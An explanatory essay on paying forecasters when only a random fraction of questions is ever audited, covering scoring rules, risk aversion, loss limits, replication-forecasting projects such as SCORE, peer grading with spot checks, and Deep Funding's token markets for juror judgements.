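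The odds of a panel's verdict are also unknown. A forecaster who dislikes that has another reason to report 0.5, which pays the same whatever the verdict. If she considers her questions together, she may feel that her mistakes on some will offset her mistakes on others, and move her forecasts less toward 0.5. Two forecasters with the same beliefs and preferences could then give different answers because only one of them considers the questions together.

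The way the organiser presents the questions may influence which of these approaches people take. In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy tested random payment on a list of similar choices, of the kind economists use to measure attitudes to risk. Random payment worked properly once people saw the choices separately. An organiser could therefore show forecasters one question per screen instead of a spreadsheet of a thousand rows.

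### From an $8 prize to a 2 percent audit

People often treat small chances as if they were larger, as buyers of lottery tickets seem to. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, represents this with a weighting function that converts a probability into the weight a person gives it. Hossain and Okui prove that lottery payments still make honesty optimal under this theory, as long as a higher probability always gets a higher weight and losing pays nothing or costs money. The result could fail if losers receive a consolation prize.

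Overweighting could even strengthen the incentive. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a probability P the weight P^0.6 and values money in proportion to its amount. Reading up on a question raises her overall chance of a $50 prize from 1.5 to 1.68 percent. The weight she gives that chance rises from 8.05 to 8.61 percent, so the reading seems worth 28 cents to her instead of 9 cents. If every question had a panel and the prize were $1, the same reading would seem worth only 6 cents.

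With scaled money, the prediction depends on the version of the theory. An honest forecast of 0.8 has a 1.6 percent chance of the larger payment and a 0.4 percent chance of the smaller. If the forecaster weights each chance separately, she overweights the rarer verdict most, and her best report is about 0.70. In later, rank-dependent versions, she gives extra weight to the best outcome instead, and her best report is about 0.87. An audit might therefore produce timid or overconfident forecasts, and only an experiment with rare, large payments could show which.

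The urn experiments used much milder conditions than a forecaster would face. The students in Hokkaido were paid for both final rounds, while in Pittsburgh each guess had a one in fifteen chance of counting towards $8. The students also knew the true odds or could calculate them, and they learned their winnings within about an hour. A forecaster would have to estimate what a panel will conclude, perhaps after hours of reading, and then wait for the panel to meet. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how people report what they believe, but very little about how much work they would do to form a belief.

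Rewards large enough to pay for real research would be even further from those tested in the laboratory. At a 2 percent audit probability, the top reward had to exceed $5,500 to justify half an hour of reading. If the city paid that reward in money, a forecaster who believes 0.8 would report about 0.51 if her risk-aversion coefficient a were 0.02, and 0.78 if it were 0.00004. Under lottery tickets, she would report honestly in both cases, but she would have only 1 percent of a risk-neutral forecaster's incentive with the higher coefficient and about 90 percent with the lower one. Experiments with an $8 prize can't show which coefficient is closer to that of a typical forecaster.

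### Penalties that forecasters cannot pay

Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who knows nothing can report 0.5 on a thousand claims and collect $750 on average, while one who correctly reports 0.8 on each collects $840 on average. Lottery tickets have the same weakness, since a report of 0.5 wins the prize three times out of four. The mayor would rather pay only for improvement over a reference forecast of 0.5, by subtracting the 75 cents it would earn, but then forecasters can lose money. At an audit probability of 2 percent, a report of 0.8 gains $10.50 if the panel endorses the claim and loses $19.50 if it rejects it.

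Suppose the city can't collect more than $10 from anyone on a single question. A forecaster who puts the chance of endorsement at 0.8 then does better by reporting 1. She earns $12.50 if the panel endorses and loses only $10 if it rejects, so she averages $8 on an audited question, while reporting 0.8 now averages $6.40. Even someone who thinks the two outcomes equally likely can expect $1.25 from reporting 1 and nothing from reporting 0.5. If forecasters care only about their average reward, they will all report 0 or 1.

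Risk aversion moves forecasts towards the middle, while a limit on losses makes them more extreme. These effects may partly cancel for some people, but the mayor couldn't rely on that. A forecaster with few savings would have a lower limit on losses, so the distortion would also depend on each person's wealth.

The usual remedy is to hold the money in advance. Hossain and Okui gave every student 1,000 yen at the start, so they could always collect the 200-yen penalty. With exactly 20 audits, a forecaster who reported 1 on everything could lose $37.50 on each audited question, so a deposit of $750 would cover every possible loss. An honest forecaster who believes 0.8 would have to put up that deposit for an average profit of $90. Many capable people would decline, and those who stayed would tend to be richer or less worried about risk.

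A smaller multiplier reduces the deposit. If the city can collect at most $10 per audited question, multiplying by about 13 instead of 50 keeps every loss within that limit and makes honest reporting optimal again for a forecaster who cares only about the average payoff. It also cuts the incentive to do research to about a quarter. Alternatively, the city could keep the full multiplier, pay the plain quadratic score or lottery tickets, and accept that most of the money would be what forecasters could have earned by writing 0.5. It could limit that waste by admitting only people who had done well on questions with known answers.

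Abramowicz's arbitrators would be less affected because they only choose between two rulings. As long as agreeing with the court pays better than disagreeing, an arbitrator does best by choosing the ruling the court is more likely to make, regardless of the limit on the penalty or how much the arbitrator dislikes risk. But if arbitrators can't pay the full penalty for a wrong ruling, people with no skill at predicting the court would find it profitable to take cases.

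## Forecasting studies that resolved only some of their questions

The laboratory experiments mostly used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Other projects have collected forecasts on questions that take a lot of work to settle, and then settled only some of them. None of these projects convened panels on questions of value, but they give some idea of how well people can forecast the result of an expensive investigation and what goes wrong when an organiser tries to carry out such investigations.

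### Three thousand papers and 37 replications

The largest project is SCORE, which began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It aimed to find ways of judging published findings in the social and behavioural sciences that are cheaper than replication, which means testing the same question with new data to see whether the result holds up. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. SCORE researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49 percent of them. The article on those attempts has 292 authors.

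Two teams forecast which papers would replicate. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets on about 300 claims a month, and the markets traded contracts whose payoff depended on the replication. The other team, repliCATS, had people discuss the claims in groups under a structured procedure, then combined their estimates by formula. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and checks them against 37 independent replications with large samples. The replications cover one paper in 81, close to the mayor's one question in 50.

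Replication Markets classified 27 of the 37 papers correctly (73 percent) and repliCATS 25 (68 percent). These are medians, and the results ranged from 25 to 28 papers for the markets and from 22 to 29 for the repliCATS groups. The Center for Open Science swaps the two best figures, giving 29 for the markets and 28 for the groups. Tossing a coin for each paper would get 27 or more right about once in 260 attempts, so the forecasters almost certainly knew something. How much they knew is less clear, because with 37 papers luck typically moves such a percentage by about 7 points in either direction.

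Both teams also had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one paper that replicated and one that didn't, in which the forecasters gave the paper that replicated a higher probability. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving all of them wouldn't change it. The mayor would want to know whether panels endorse about 80 percent of the proposals to which forecasters give 0.8, and neither measure shows this.

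Thirty-seven replications are even less useful for judging individual forecasters. A trader who bet on 300 of the 3,000 papers could expect about four of them to be among the 37, but about 29 results are needed to distinguish even accurate forecasts of 0.8 from forecasts of 0.5.

### Which papers got a replication, and when

An audit should choose claims at random, but a claim can be replicated only if a team is able and willing to do the work. *Next steps for the SCORE project* describes how the Center for Open Science drew a stratified sample of papers, which represents different parts of the literature in planned proportions, and extracted 7,066 claims from it by hand. The Center then worked with hundreds of researchers to replicate or reanalyse a subset. Repeating an online survey is much easier than repeating a ten-year study of firms, so the 37 papers can't be treated as a random sample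 of the 3,000, even though the original sampling was careful.

This could distort the measured accuracy a good deal. Suppose forecasters are right about 80 percent of survey experiments and 60 percent of field studies. With equal numbers of each, their true accuracy is 70 percent. If replication teams can manage 30 survey experiments but only 7 field studies, the expected accuracy on those 37 is 76 percent. Dividing each paper's score by its chance of selection would correct the estimate, but only if the organiser knows those chances and none of them is zero.

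Traders can also guess which studies nobody will repeat, so they have little reason to read those papers. A city has an easier task because it can use the same procedure and much the same staff for a panel on parking or on libraries. It would still have to avoid dropping a randomly drawn question because, say, experts on it were hard to book.

The replications also arrived late. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis by a member of the Replication Markets collaboration, omits the comparison with replications because COVID-19 restrictions had delayed them. Gordon expected them to be complete in 2022, and the comparison was published in 2026. To a forecaster who discounts future money by 10 percent a year, a reward due in five years is worth 62 percent of its face value today. Like an unscaled audit, the delay leaves her best report unchanged but reduces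 how much research she will do.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used market prices to choose which of 41 experiments to replicate. The 162 social scientists who traded in the market knew this. Such a targeted audit lets researchers spend their money on the experiments whose prices look most interesting, but a trader who can push a price past the cutoff can also affect whether her own bet is resolved. The market's accuracy on the selected experiments also can't be taken as its accuracy on all 41.

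SCORE also tried cheaper, automated forecasters, built by three teams. One was a prediction market populated by bots. The Center for Open Science reports that none was consistently effective at predicting which claims would replicate, although earlier studies had been more encouraging. This result may not carry over to current language models, but it's a reason to test a machine forecaster on audited questions before relying on it for unaudited ones.

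### One researcher and ten claims about the Industrial Revolution

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small project that followed the proposed design much more closely. People forecast what a single researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about claims in a history book. She was known for blog posts that test books by checking a few of their claims, so forecasters could study her earlier judgments.

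Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrial development in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than that of the Continent. She spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what her estimate would be after about 45 minutes of research. They gave a probability distribution over her possible answers and added comments with their sources and reasoning.

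The organisers drew eight of the ten claims with a random number generator, and the forecasters didn't know in advance which ones Van Nostrand would research. Each claim therefore had an 80 percent chance of being audited, so the multiplier would be only 1.25. The project shows that people can work under this kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't test how they respond to rare audits with large payments. The organisers note in a footnote that if forecasters answered more questions than Van Nostrand could judge, the rewards would have to rise in proportion.

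Forecasters received a base sum, plus a payment proportional to how far they outperformed the group's combined forecast. After seeing the results, the organisers doubled the payments because the scoring had been too harsh. This was generous, but if organisers did it regularly, forecasters would learn not to trust the published rule.

The forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting, and some had a strong record. The average of their forecasts earned a logarithmic score of −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70 percent to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event 5 percent. The forecasters had therefore anticipated most of what she learned in 45 minutes, at least on these eight claims.

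Forecasts from a second group, recruited later through an online work platform, scored about as badly as the three-minute estimates. Its members earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three. They also spent less effort, and nobody told them that Van Nostrand had chosen the claims and would be judging them. It's impossible to say how much of the gap came from skill, effort or knowledge of the judge. A city that recruits forecasters should tell them as much as it can about how its panels work, or it may wrongly conclude that people unfamiliar with the procedure don't know the subject.

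### Letting the judge see the forecasters' evidence

Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments before she reached her conclusions, but only after the organisers had removed every probability and opinion. In a comment on British law, for instance, they left the point that the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had strengthened merchants, but cut the writer's view that the claim was probably true. She saw the full forecasts only after settling on an answer, which she was then free to change but never did.

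Van Nostrand roughly estimated that the comments saved her between nothing and an hour per question. However, removing opinions doesn't remove the influence that forecasters gain by choosing the evidence. Someone who has forecast that Van Nostrand will accept a claim can supply three good sources in its favour and leave out a fourth against it. The organisers listed this among the project's weaknesses. A city that used forecasters' research in its briefings could have someone else look for opposing evidence, though that would use up some of the time saved.

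The organisers also tested the consistency of Van Nostrand's judgments. She spent another three hours on each of two claims drawn at random from the eight, and a week later she reread her notes on the other six and judged them again. Her answers stayed highly consistent. This rules out some carelessness, but she could still have a mistaken view of economic history that three more hours would not change.

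### When forecasting costs more than the answer

The organisers estimated that a combined forecast from the 19 mailing-list forecasters cost 20 percent more than having Van Nostrand research the question herself. This includes the value of the forecasters' time but not the organisers' work. The forecasters provided about 73 percent as much information per unit of cost as she did.

If a forecast costs f times as much as an investigation and each question is audited with probability p, the design costs an average of f + p investigations per question, compared with 1 for investigating everything. When f is 1.2, the design is more expensive however rare the audits are. Its only advantage then is speed, because 19 people can work in parallel, while Van Nostrand has to take the questions one at a time.

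Most of the information came from the first two forecasts on each question. If every forecaster cost the same, two would cost about 13 percent as much as Van Nostrand, and auditing a tenth of the questions would bring the total to about 23 percent of the cost of asking her every question. This estimate is probably too optimistic. The first person to answer most questions was also one of the best, and later forecasters may have added little because they could see the group's current average.

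The comparison is much more favorable for endorsement forecasts. Van Nostrand needed 45 minutes for a claim, while a panel needs many people for days, so a forecast that takes one person more than 45 minutes can still be very little work compared with a panel.

### What people think after a few more minutes

The research organisation Ought and researchers at Oxford asked whether a computer could learn to predict considered judgments from hasty ones. Considered judgments are slow to collect, and Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* mentions five hours of research for a single one. A hasty judgment takes seconds and often matches the one the same person reaches later.

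Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, gave people two kinds of question. Some were estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were statements by American politicians and journalists, which people judged true or false with the help of online research. For each question, people gave a quick initial probability and could revise it twice. On the estimates, they had 15 seconds for the first answer, another 60 for the second and another 180 for the third. On the political statements, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

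The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 volunteers. They had first tried paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but found it hard to design a payment that would make people try without tempting them to look up the estimates. The paid workers could also write 50 percent for everything. An organiser who pays the plain quadratic score faces the same problem.

Every question in the data has a slow judgment, so the researchers hid most of these judgments to simulate a shortage. In the most severe version, a program learned from data that kept the fast judgments but was missing 97 percent of the slow ones. It then had to predict slow judgments it hadn't seen. The table gives the average squared error for some of the methods.

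| Method | Estimates, all slow judgments available | Estimates, 97 percent hidden | Political statements, all available | Political statements, 97 percent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on people's judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Predict that everyone is certain of the right answer | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
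| Predict the average response to true or to false statements | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On the estimates, the regression kept 60 percent of its advantage over a constant forecast of 0.5 even with nearly all the slow judgments removed. This suggests that a city might get decent forecasts from a quick poll on every question and panels on a few. But Evans and colleagues warn that their data are a poor test, because the fast and slow judgments were more alike than they had hoped. When people barely change their minds, a hasty answer is a good guide to the later one. Even the slowest answers took at most eight minutes, and nobody discussed a question with anyone else.

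The regression also used other people's judgments of the same question and ignored the question's wording, so it can't make predictions about a proposal that nobody has judged yet. Methods designed to learn more about individual people and questions did worse, partly because half the participants answered five questions or fewer. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled.

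The third row of the table shows that a program that was given every right answer, and predicted that people would find it and be certain of it, did much worse than one that always predicted 0.5. Having the right answers helped only when the program was also given information about how people typically respond to true and false statements. The same applies to forecasting endorsement. A transport economist who is sure that the traffic charge would work shouldn't report 1 unless she is also sure that the panel will agree.

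### Grading essays with a few spot checks

Suppose students grade one another's essays and the teacher regrades some of them. Gao and colleagues found that paying students for agreement on the remaining essays doesn't let the teacher check fewer essays than a fixed payment would, even though it seems to use extra information.

Suppose that grading an essay carefully takes effort a student values at 1 point. If the teacher regrades that essay, careful grading earns the student 10 points more than a grade based on a glance at the essay's length. If the student receives a fixed number of points for each essay that isn't regraded, the teacher has to regrade at least 10 percent of the essays for the average gain from careful grading to match the effort.

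Now suppose that students instead get 5 points on an unchecked essay if they agree with a classmate. If everyone else grades by length, a student who does the same always agrees, while a careful student agrees perhaps half the time. Being careful now costs her 1 point of effort plus an average of 2.5 points on each unchecked essay. It pays only when:

10p ≥ 1 + 2.5 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be at least 28 percent. The agreement payment was meant to support honest grading, but once the class has settled on a shortcut, the payment penalizes anyone who abandons the shortcut.

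The teacher might not need to make the shortcut unprofitable for a lone student. It could be enough that the whole class would be better off grading carefully, in the hope that students then settle on that. But careful graders sometimes disagree. If they agree 80 percent of the time, they get an average of 4 points on an unchecked essay, while students who all grade by length get 5. The class does better by being careful only when:

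10p + 4 × (1 − p) − 1 ≥ 5 × (1 − p)

This gives a minimum of about 18 percent, still well above 10. The general proof covers both routes. It applies whenever grading by the shortcut would be a stable arrangement if no grades were checked and the effort of grading were ignored, and would reward everyone at least as much as honest grading and at least one person more. Gao and colleagues show that the agreement schemes they examined meet this condition under natural assumptions.

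The result depends on how pessimistic one is about the class. If all the other students grade carefully, the agreement payment rewards a student for being careful too, and the teacher might need no checks. A defender of agreement payments can therefore argue that students will settle on honesty because it's the obvious thing to do. Several of the experiments that Gao and colleagues cite found that people reported truthfully under such schemes, but another found that they colluded on uninformative answers.

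De Alfaro and others proposed a peer-grading scheme that avoids the trap by arranging students in layers. The teacher checks only the top layer's grades, which are then used to check the next layer's, and so on down. Because students in the top layer have to be careful, those below them do best by being careful too, so honest grading is the only stable outcome. However, every student has to know which layer they are in, and an error at the top can pass all the way down.

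There is also some practical evidence for fixed payments with spot checks. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier version of their system worked well in a large class over three years. Grades are convenient rewards because a teacher can give as many points as she likes. The proof assumes that rewards cost nothing and that students care only about their average reward. Neither assumption holds for a city that pays $48 on a few questions.

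### Answers that depend on who checks

Regrading an essay against a marking guide or running a replication's statistical test gives a firmer answer than asking a panel what a city ought to do. But whether a replication succeeds still depends on how success is defined. The SCORE researchers applied 13 criteria to their replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. A forecaster who understood the studies perfectly but expected the strictest criterion would have been badly wrong under the most lenient one.

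A panel also needs such a rule. If 60 percent of its members support the traffic charge, it endorses the charge under majority rule but rejects it under a two-thirds rule. The organiser can remove this ambiguity by announcing the rule before anyone makes a forecast.

A rule doesn't guarantee that a second panel would agree with the first. SCORE also had at least five analysts independently re-examine the data behind each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science, 74 percent of the analyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. The analysts of each paper had the same data and question, but when they disagreed, no forecaster could have reliably predicted what the next one would conclude. Members of a panel on the traffic charge differ in their priorities as well as their methods,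 and more data may not resolve their disagreements.

Delay also does more harm when the question concerns values. If an experiment found a real pattern in human behaviour, a replication five years later should usually still find it, but residents' considered view of a traffic charge may change within a year if a new tram line opens. An endorsement forecast therefore has to specify when the panel would meet, and an organiser who postpones the audits scores people on a different question from the one they answered.

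Evans and colleagues pointed out that their method does not require questions with objective answers. They tried a third task, in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers would be for their own work, so the right answer depended partly on each researcher's goals. Too few volunteers took part for them to analyse the results.

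## Markets in which jurors evaluate only some of the questions

Since late 2024, two projects have used real money to reward forecasts of judgements, most of which nobody will ever make. In Deep Funding, models and traders forecast how much credit jurors would give to the software projects behind Ethereum. In an experiment by Kleros, an online arbitration service, traders forecast how one man would rate 16 films, of which he watched five. Neither project involves deliberation about values. The software jurors typically spent a few minutes on a comparison, and a person can rate a film without weighing arguments with others. But both projects had to solve the mayor's problem of rewarding forecasts on many questions when only a few would be answered.

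### From a contest to a market

Ethereum runs on open-source software, which anyone can use for free, so its developers rely heavily on grants. Deep Funding divides grants according to how much credit each piece of software deserves. A few dozen core projects depend on thousands of others, and expert jurors have time to judge only a small share of them.

The first version was a contest that began collecting jurors' answers in December 2024. Entrants built models that gave a weight to every link between a project and the software it depends on. In Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*, jurors express preferences on a randomly selected set of contributions, and the models that agree best with them determine how the money is distributed everywhere else. Entrants had until 30 June 2025 and competed for $30,000, according to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*.

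Jurors looked at two projects, chose the more valuable one and said how many times more valuable it was. The organisers then calculated the weights that came closest to all these ratios, using a formula that limits the influence of extreme answers.

Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for the designers' move from a contest to a market in 2025. Someone can enter a contest with ten models under ten names and collect a prize for whichever gets lucky, but in a market they must put money behind each model and will lose it on the bad ones. Traders can also stick to the projects they know, while contest entrants had to weight every project. Organisers can also repeat a market regularly with less work.

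A trial in late 2025 covered 45 projects and ran a contest alongside the market. The next version was part of GG24, the 24th funding round of Gitcoin, which organises grants for open-source software. It had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and their dependencies. Most of the new projects came from a list of 201. The organisers used the trial's winning model to select 80 of these, then removed those that broke the round's rules, leaving 53. They also used the model to set the opening prices.

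*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains GG24's three kinds of market with an example. Suppose the first market gives go-ethereum, a program for running Ethereum, a tenth of the credit, which is worth $35,000. The second market forecasts go-ethereum's originality, the share of that credit that belongs to its own developers rather than to the software it builds on. If that is 80 percent, go-ethereum keeps $28,000. The third market divides the other $7,000 among its dependencies.

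In the first market, the jurors' comparisons are meant to produce a weight for every project, so every bet can be settled. In the other two, the plan was for jurors to evaluate only some of the projects.

### One dollar, one token for every question

Suppose there are 100 projects and jurors will judge the originality of 10, drawn at random. The design by Yeung and colleagues then works as follows:

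1. Anyone can exchange $1 for a set of 100 tokens, one for each project.
2. A token pays 10 cents if jurors evaluate its project, and nothing if they don't.
3. Its holder can split it into an UP token and a DOWN token. If jurors put the project's originality at 0.8, UP pays 8 of the 10 cents and DOWN pays the other 2.
4. Traders buy and sell UP and DOWN tokens, and pay for them in that project's own tokens. If an UP token costs 0.6 of a project token, the market's forecast of originality is 0.6.

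In general, with N questions and s evaluations, a token pays 1/s dollars if jurors evaluate its question. A full set always pays back exactly $1, because s of its tokens pay 1/s each. With a random draw, every token has the same chance of paying, which is s/N. Its fair price is therefore:

(s/N) × (1/s) = 1/N

When jurors do evaluate the question, the token pays N/s times its fair price. The audit probability p is s/N, so the multiplier is 1/p, as in inverse-probability scaling. In the example, a token worth 1 cent pays 10 cents. The organiser doesn't have to calculate the multiplier or fund it, because the money comes from the tokens on the 90 projects that nobody evaluated. For the mayor's 1,000 questions and 20 panels, a dollar would buy 1,000 tokens worth a tenth of a cent each, and every token on an audited question would pay 5 cents.

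A trader who puts in $100 gets 100 tokens on each project, worth $1 per project. Suppose UP costs 0.6 on every project, and she correctly expects a score of 0.8. If her trades are too small to move the prices, she can turn each 100 tokens into about 167 UP tokens. These pay $13.33 on each evaluated project, compared with $10 for the original tokens. She gains about $33 over ten evaluations.

Under the rule in Buterin's 2018 proposal, where people get their money back on any question nobody judges, she would have to spread the $100 over the 100 projects, a dollar on each. She would get $90 back and gain only about $3.30 on the other $10. With the tokens, the whole $100 backs her forecast on every project at once, but she also takes more risk. If jurors gave every evaluated project a zero, she would lose all $100 instead of $10.

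However, she can never owe more than the $100, because she has already paid it. This removes the problem of forecasters who can't pay their penalties and therefore gamble on extreme forecasts. It doesn't help capable people who have no money to stake, so the designers kept a separate contest for them.

### Why random evaluation leaves the prices unbiased

An UP token pays nothing unless jurors evaluate its project, so traders should price it by the score they expect in that case. The chance of an evaluation affects the UP token and the project token equally, and therefore cancels out of the price of one in terms of the other. What remains is:

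price of UP = average score, given that jurors evaluate the project

Yeung and colleagues argue that a random choice of projects is unrelated to the scores, so this is the average score, as in the proof for scaled rewards. The prices of the 90 unevaluated projects are therefore forecasts of what jurors would have said about them, which the organisers need to divide the money.

However, the same document describes other ways to choose what to evaluate. Jurors assess projects whose prices swing a lot or show signs of manipulation, and anyone who disagrees with a price can pay for an evaluation. The jurors' verdict can then replace the market price when the organisers divide the money. Gitcoin's rules for GG24 similarly allow evaluators to override the market if prices are volatile or seem manipulated.

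These exceptions help deter manipulation. A developer who buys up tokens to inflate his project's share will be more careful if anyone can pay for a jury evaluation. The designers expect this threat to be enough, so that people rarely have to pay for one. But if these evaluations also settle the tokens, the argument that prices are unbiased no longer holds.

For example, suppose that half of projects would get an originality score of 0.8 and half would get 0.4, but traders can't tell which are which. The right forecast for each is then 0.6. The organisers evaluate 10 percent of projects at random. Developers know their own project's score, and those with the better projects pay for evaluations of another 10 percent of them. The better projects are now twice as common as the weaker ones among those evaluated, so the average score there is 0.67. Traders who understand this will pay 0.67 for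 UP tokens on every project. The weaker projects then keep a larger share of the money than they would if all evaluations were random, even though their developers didn't pay for any.

Selecting projects by volatility can bias prices in the same way if, for example, projects with weak claims attract more argument. Traders would also neglect projects with stable prices. A trader with a strong position on a project could buy and sell its tokens back and forth to make the price look volatile.

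As with the mayor's extra panels, the simplest remedy is to leave requested evaluations out of the settlement and let them affect only the funding. The earlier correction for targeted audits also works with the token design. Suppose that when trading closes, 10 of the 100 projects look suspicious, and the organisers draw five of those and five of the other 90. If tokens on the suspicious projects pay 2 cents if drawn and the others pay 18, every token is again worth 1 cent before the draw. A full set still pays $1, since 5 × 2 + 5 × 18 is 100.

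In GG24, a committee of three also chooses which judgements count. Anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account, can evaluate projects, but the committee accepts only judgements with strong written reasons. This may well improve the quality of the judgements, but nobody knows the chance that the committee will accept a given one, so the organisers can't correct for the selection. The committee is also the main safeguard against traders who submit judgements in favour of their own bets.

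### What the jurors' answers looked like

A volunteer who had helped design the jury process analysed 611 comparisons that 51 jurors made between 24 December 2024 and 31 March 2025. Of these, 402 were between Ethereum's core projects, which are fairly similar in importance. The other 209 were between pieces of software that those projects depend on, which range from critical libraries to minor utilities.

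When two jurors compared the same pair of core projects, they chose the same one 63 percent of the time. For the more diverse dependencies, they agreed 89 percent of the time. Random choices would give 50 percent agreement. The figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively, so each could easily be off by 6 points.

Agreement of 63 percent between jurors limits how accurately a forecaster can predict their answers. If every juror independently has the same chance of choosing the more popular project in a pair, that chance must be about 75 percent. A forecaster who knew the more popular project in every pair would still mispredict a single juror's answer about a quarter of the time. Combining many comparisons reduces this noise, but only if enough jurors take part.

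The jurors decided quickly, taking a median of 2.8 minutes for a pair of core projects and 1.3 minutes for a pair of dependencies, including the time to type an explanation. During the design process, people had suggested anything from five seconds to ten minutes. The volunteer found little sign that jurors who took longer reached better decisions, and concluded that the organisers should ask for more comparisons at a faster pace. That may be right for software, but the volunteer compared different jurors who spent slightly different amounts of time, so the analysis can't show how one juror's view would change after a day of reading and discussion.

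Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes similar results for a trial data set of about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors. The jurors disagreed 40 percent of the time about which project was more valuable. The median juror said that one project was 5 times as valuable as the other, but in the weights that best fitted all the answers, the median ratio was 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three.

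Some of that gap may come from disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of jurors say that project A is 5 times as valuable as B, and 40 percent say that B is 5 times as valuable as A. Averaging the logarithms of their answers gives a ratio of 1.4 in favour of A, even if every juror meant what they said. Still, some answers look careless. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as the editing tool Remix. The juror had no way of seeing the result once the organisers had combined this with all the other answers, which was that Solidity received about a quarter of the money.

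### A better tool, but few jurors

Niemerg built a new tool, Verdict, to address these problems in GG24. Jurors pick the three projects they consider most valuable, and the tool adds seven at random, which they can swap for other random ones. They then compare projects in pairs and judge the originality of three more, also chosen at random. One language model summarizes each project, and another suggests which project in a pair is more valuable and by how much. Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature.

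Verdict's public launch in December 2025 drew a lot of attention, including a repost by Buterin, but after about three months roughly 50 people had logged in and 20 had completed the whole process. Most of the data came from jurors an organiser had contacted personally. Nearly all the judgements about dependencies came from sessions in which he sat with a developer or talked them through it on a call. Niemerg concludes that a lack of motivation, rather than the tool, limited participation, since busy experts won't do this for long out of goodwill.

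Niemerg suggests funding a project only if someone connected with it completes an evaluation. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would gain from rating their own projects highly, so the organisers should probably have them judge other projects.

The GG24 organisers counted about 500 judgements from 50 evaluators. Of these, 200 compared core projects and 50 concerned originality. The 98 projects form 4,753 possible pairs, so the comparisons could cover at most 4 percent of them. There was about one originality judgement for every two projects, so a single person's opinion could settle many of the bets on originality.

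The aids that made jurors' work easier may also have influenced their answers. Jurors judging dependencies see a table in which a language model has already filled in all the weights. In early sessions, developers with about 70 dependencies to judge corrected perhaps four to seven weights. Niemerg also used the model's estimates to set the opening prices of the dependency market. If jurors leave most of the weights unchanged, those opening prices will look accurate whether or not they are right.

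In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few of the pre-filled weights, so he treated those weights as the best guide to their answers. He was right to forecast the verdict, but the verdict partly repeated the language model's weights.

Earlier, asking developers to compare random pairs of dependencies had largely failed because the lists were full of irrelevant items. The developers who used the table with pre-filled weights made some real corrections. One argued for much more weight on a library because of its role in planned work that the model had no information about. The organisers could measure the influence of the pre-filled weights by giving a random few developers the same list with the numbers left blank.

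### How well the forecasts did

The trial's contest drew 30 entries, and traders staked more than $10,000 in its market. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers took this as good news, but traders can profit from one another's mistakes even if the final prices are inaccurate.

The organisers' own losses are more informative. They put about $44,000 into the market so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and got about $38,000 back. Traders generally take money from such a pool by moving prices towards the eventual answer, so the $6,000 loss suggests that the traders improved on the opening prices overall. The organisers describe the loss as the cost of the information, assuming that the market moved closer to the jurors' scores. They could check this by comparing the opening and closing prices with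 those scores, but *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* does not include this comparison.

GG24 itself had attracted only $1,500 in trades when the organisers wrote that report, or about $15 per project, for a market meant to divide $350,000. With so little trading, prices may have stayed close to the opening weights, in which case the trial's winning model was effectively dividing the money. Or a few hundred dollars may have been enough to move prices, in which case projects could cheaply buy a larger share, since each percentage point of weight is worth $3,500. The organisers argue that anyone who inflates a price hands a profit to other traders, but this deters manipulation only if other traders take part.

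The organisers recognise that trades hardly move the prices if they put too much money into the pool, and that prices swing wildly if they put in too little. They planned to settle the bets after the next round, GG25, so traders would also have to wait months for their profits.

In the contest that ran alongside GG24, an entrant called Achankun reached the top of the leaderboard by copying answers the organisers had released. The contest scored entries by adding up the differences between their weights and the jury's. Achankun had spent months adjusting a model against the public leaderboard, reducing its error from 0.43 to 0.26. With an error of 0.26, about 13 percent of the money would go to different projects than the jury intended. On 3 June 2026, more than two weeks before the contest closed, the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. Achankun copied them and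 gave the other 48 projects almost nothing, which reduced the error to practically zero.

Achankun's entry matched the 50 known answers exactly but gave no useful forecasts for the 48 projects it was supposed to predict. The organisers had held back some jury data for the final ranking, which should penalise such entries if the data includes enough of those 48 projects. Another entrant, wizofoz09, also copied the 50 known weights but estimated the rest, and was in third place when the contest closed.

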